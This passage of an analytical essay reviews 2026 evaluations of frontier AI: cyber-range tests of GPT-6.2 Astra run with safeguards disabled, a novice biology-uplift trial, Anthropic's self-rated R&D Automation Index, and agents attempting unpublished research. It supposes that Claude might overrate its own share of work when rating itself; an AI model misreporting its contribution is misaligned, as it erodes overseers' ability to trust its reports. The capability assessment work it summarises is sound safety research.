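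Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time, but that rate may not hold on other networks. Help Net Security lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and no human defenders were watching. The network was also small and had no cloud services. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because larger budgets or better software might improve it. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against a company whose security team is watching for intruders.

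Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, got more mixed results with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in the company's "Atomic" suite at least once, but averaged 59% on its scenario benchmark. The gap looks large partly because "at least once" is the easier standard. On real software and hardware, the model solved 30% of "Medium" challenges, 39% of "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. People assigned these difficulty labels, and the model did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones, so failure at one level doesn't safely rule out success at the next.

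### Novices in a laboratory

AI could also be dangerous as an adviser to a person who does the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

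Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. From it, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any improvement.

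Nine completions are too few to establish that these two results conflict. The ratio of the two groups' success rates on the full sequence was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the pooled estimate of 1.42, so the trial didn't show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. The pooled estimate draws on many more successes, but its interval still includes no effect and slight harm.

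AI may also have helped most with a task that wasn't what kept people from finishing. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it. But they still had to assemble the DNA, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for that. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. If nearly everyone fails at one task, helping with another won't let many more people finish.

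For the same reason, gains on separate tasks can't simply be multiplied to get the gain on the core sequence, because the same few able people may succeed at everything. Cubing 1.42 would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing the sequence, but the pooled model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, but the 21 results aren't independent, because a group that is ahead at one step has more people available to attempt the next.

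The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, so an assessor who checked only their knowledge might have expected them to help novices much more than they did. But a novice also has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out instructions by hand. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

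The trial can't rule out the danger, because it used models from mid-2025 and its intervals include the possibility that AI more than doubles success. It also can't confirm the danger, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and had participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end.

### How much of its research Anthropic gives to AI

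Safety researchers also want to know how close AI is to automating AI research, since that could make AI improve much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is already speeding up its own development, and that evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first version of such a measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined records of its own work, including Slack messages, and rated how far AI had automated that work. It used the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI proposed with its task list for AI research. The share of work at level 4 ("leads"), where AI does most of a task under supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at level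 5, full automation.

Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its research speed. This is compatible with the index. Suppose that its percentages are shares of working time, that AI makes the work it leads four times as fast and the work it collaborates on 1.5 times as fast, and that the last tenth is unchanged. The total time then falls to

0.26/4 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.59

of what it was, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did the 26% instantly and nothing else sped up, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. People also have to check what AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

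The share of work that Claude leads can rise even if no existing work gets faster. If Anthropic's staff did the same work as in February in the same time, and Claude led extra experiments amounting to 35% more work, Claude would lead 26% of the new total. Some of those experiments might be valuable, but others might be ones that nobody thought worth running when they required a person's time.

The index also depends on how Anthropic divides the work. If Claude does three of a project's four equal parts alone, an assessor could rate the whole project at level 4 or rate only three-quarters of it at level 5. Anthropic is also rating itself, using its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude overrates its own part in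 a project by a similar amount every month, the rise from February to August could still be real even though the level is wrong. If the rating model or the way staff keep records changed between those months, even the rise would be doubtful.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Asking staff how much faster they work is a less reliable check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

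METR also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The same criticism applies generally to arguments that rule out fast progress because AI still can't do some part of research, since people can do that part while AI does the rest.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Reproducing a published study is a natural first test of whether AI can do research, and Anthropic calls it a prerequisite for original work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, AI systems' success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. That removes one reason for ruling out automated research, but it doesn't show that AI can answer a new research question.

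In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

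The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the trial had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, though the organisers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

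The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They began with hypotheses like those of the original authors, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. A list of skills might have included "finding weaknesses in a draft", which the agents had tools to do, but they didn't use the criticism to decide what to do next.

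Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable anyway. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected the second time. The results for the two AI papers weren't borderline, though, and both reviewers were confident. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither model is the newest any longer, so current systems might do better.

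The rejections are consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because at level 4 a person chooses the task, corrects the AI's course and approves the result, and so supplies much of the judgement that the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving a system against a clear measure, which agents already do well. If it is mostly the latter, AI could speed up development considerably even if NeurIPS would still reject the papers it writes.

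A useful next trial would have the original author spend half an hour a day approving or rejecting the agent's choice of what to try next. If that were enough to turn a rejected paper into a good one, the agent's lack of judgement would limit how independently AI can do research much more than how fast a company with a few good researchers could make progress.
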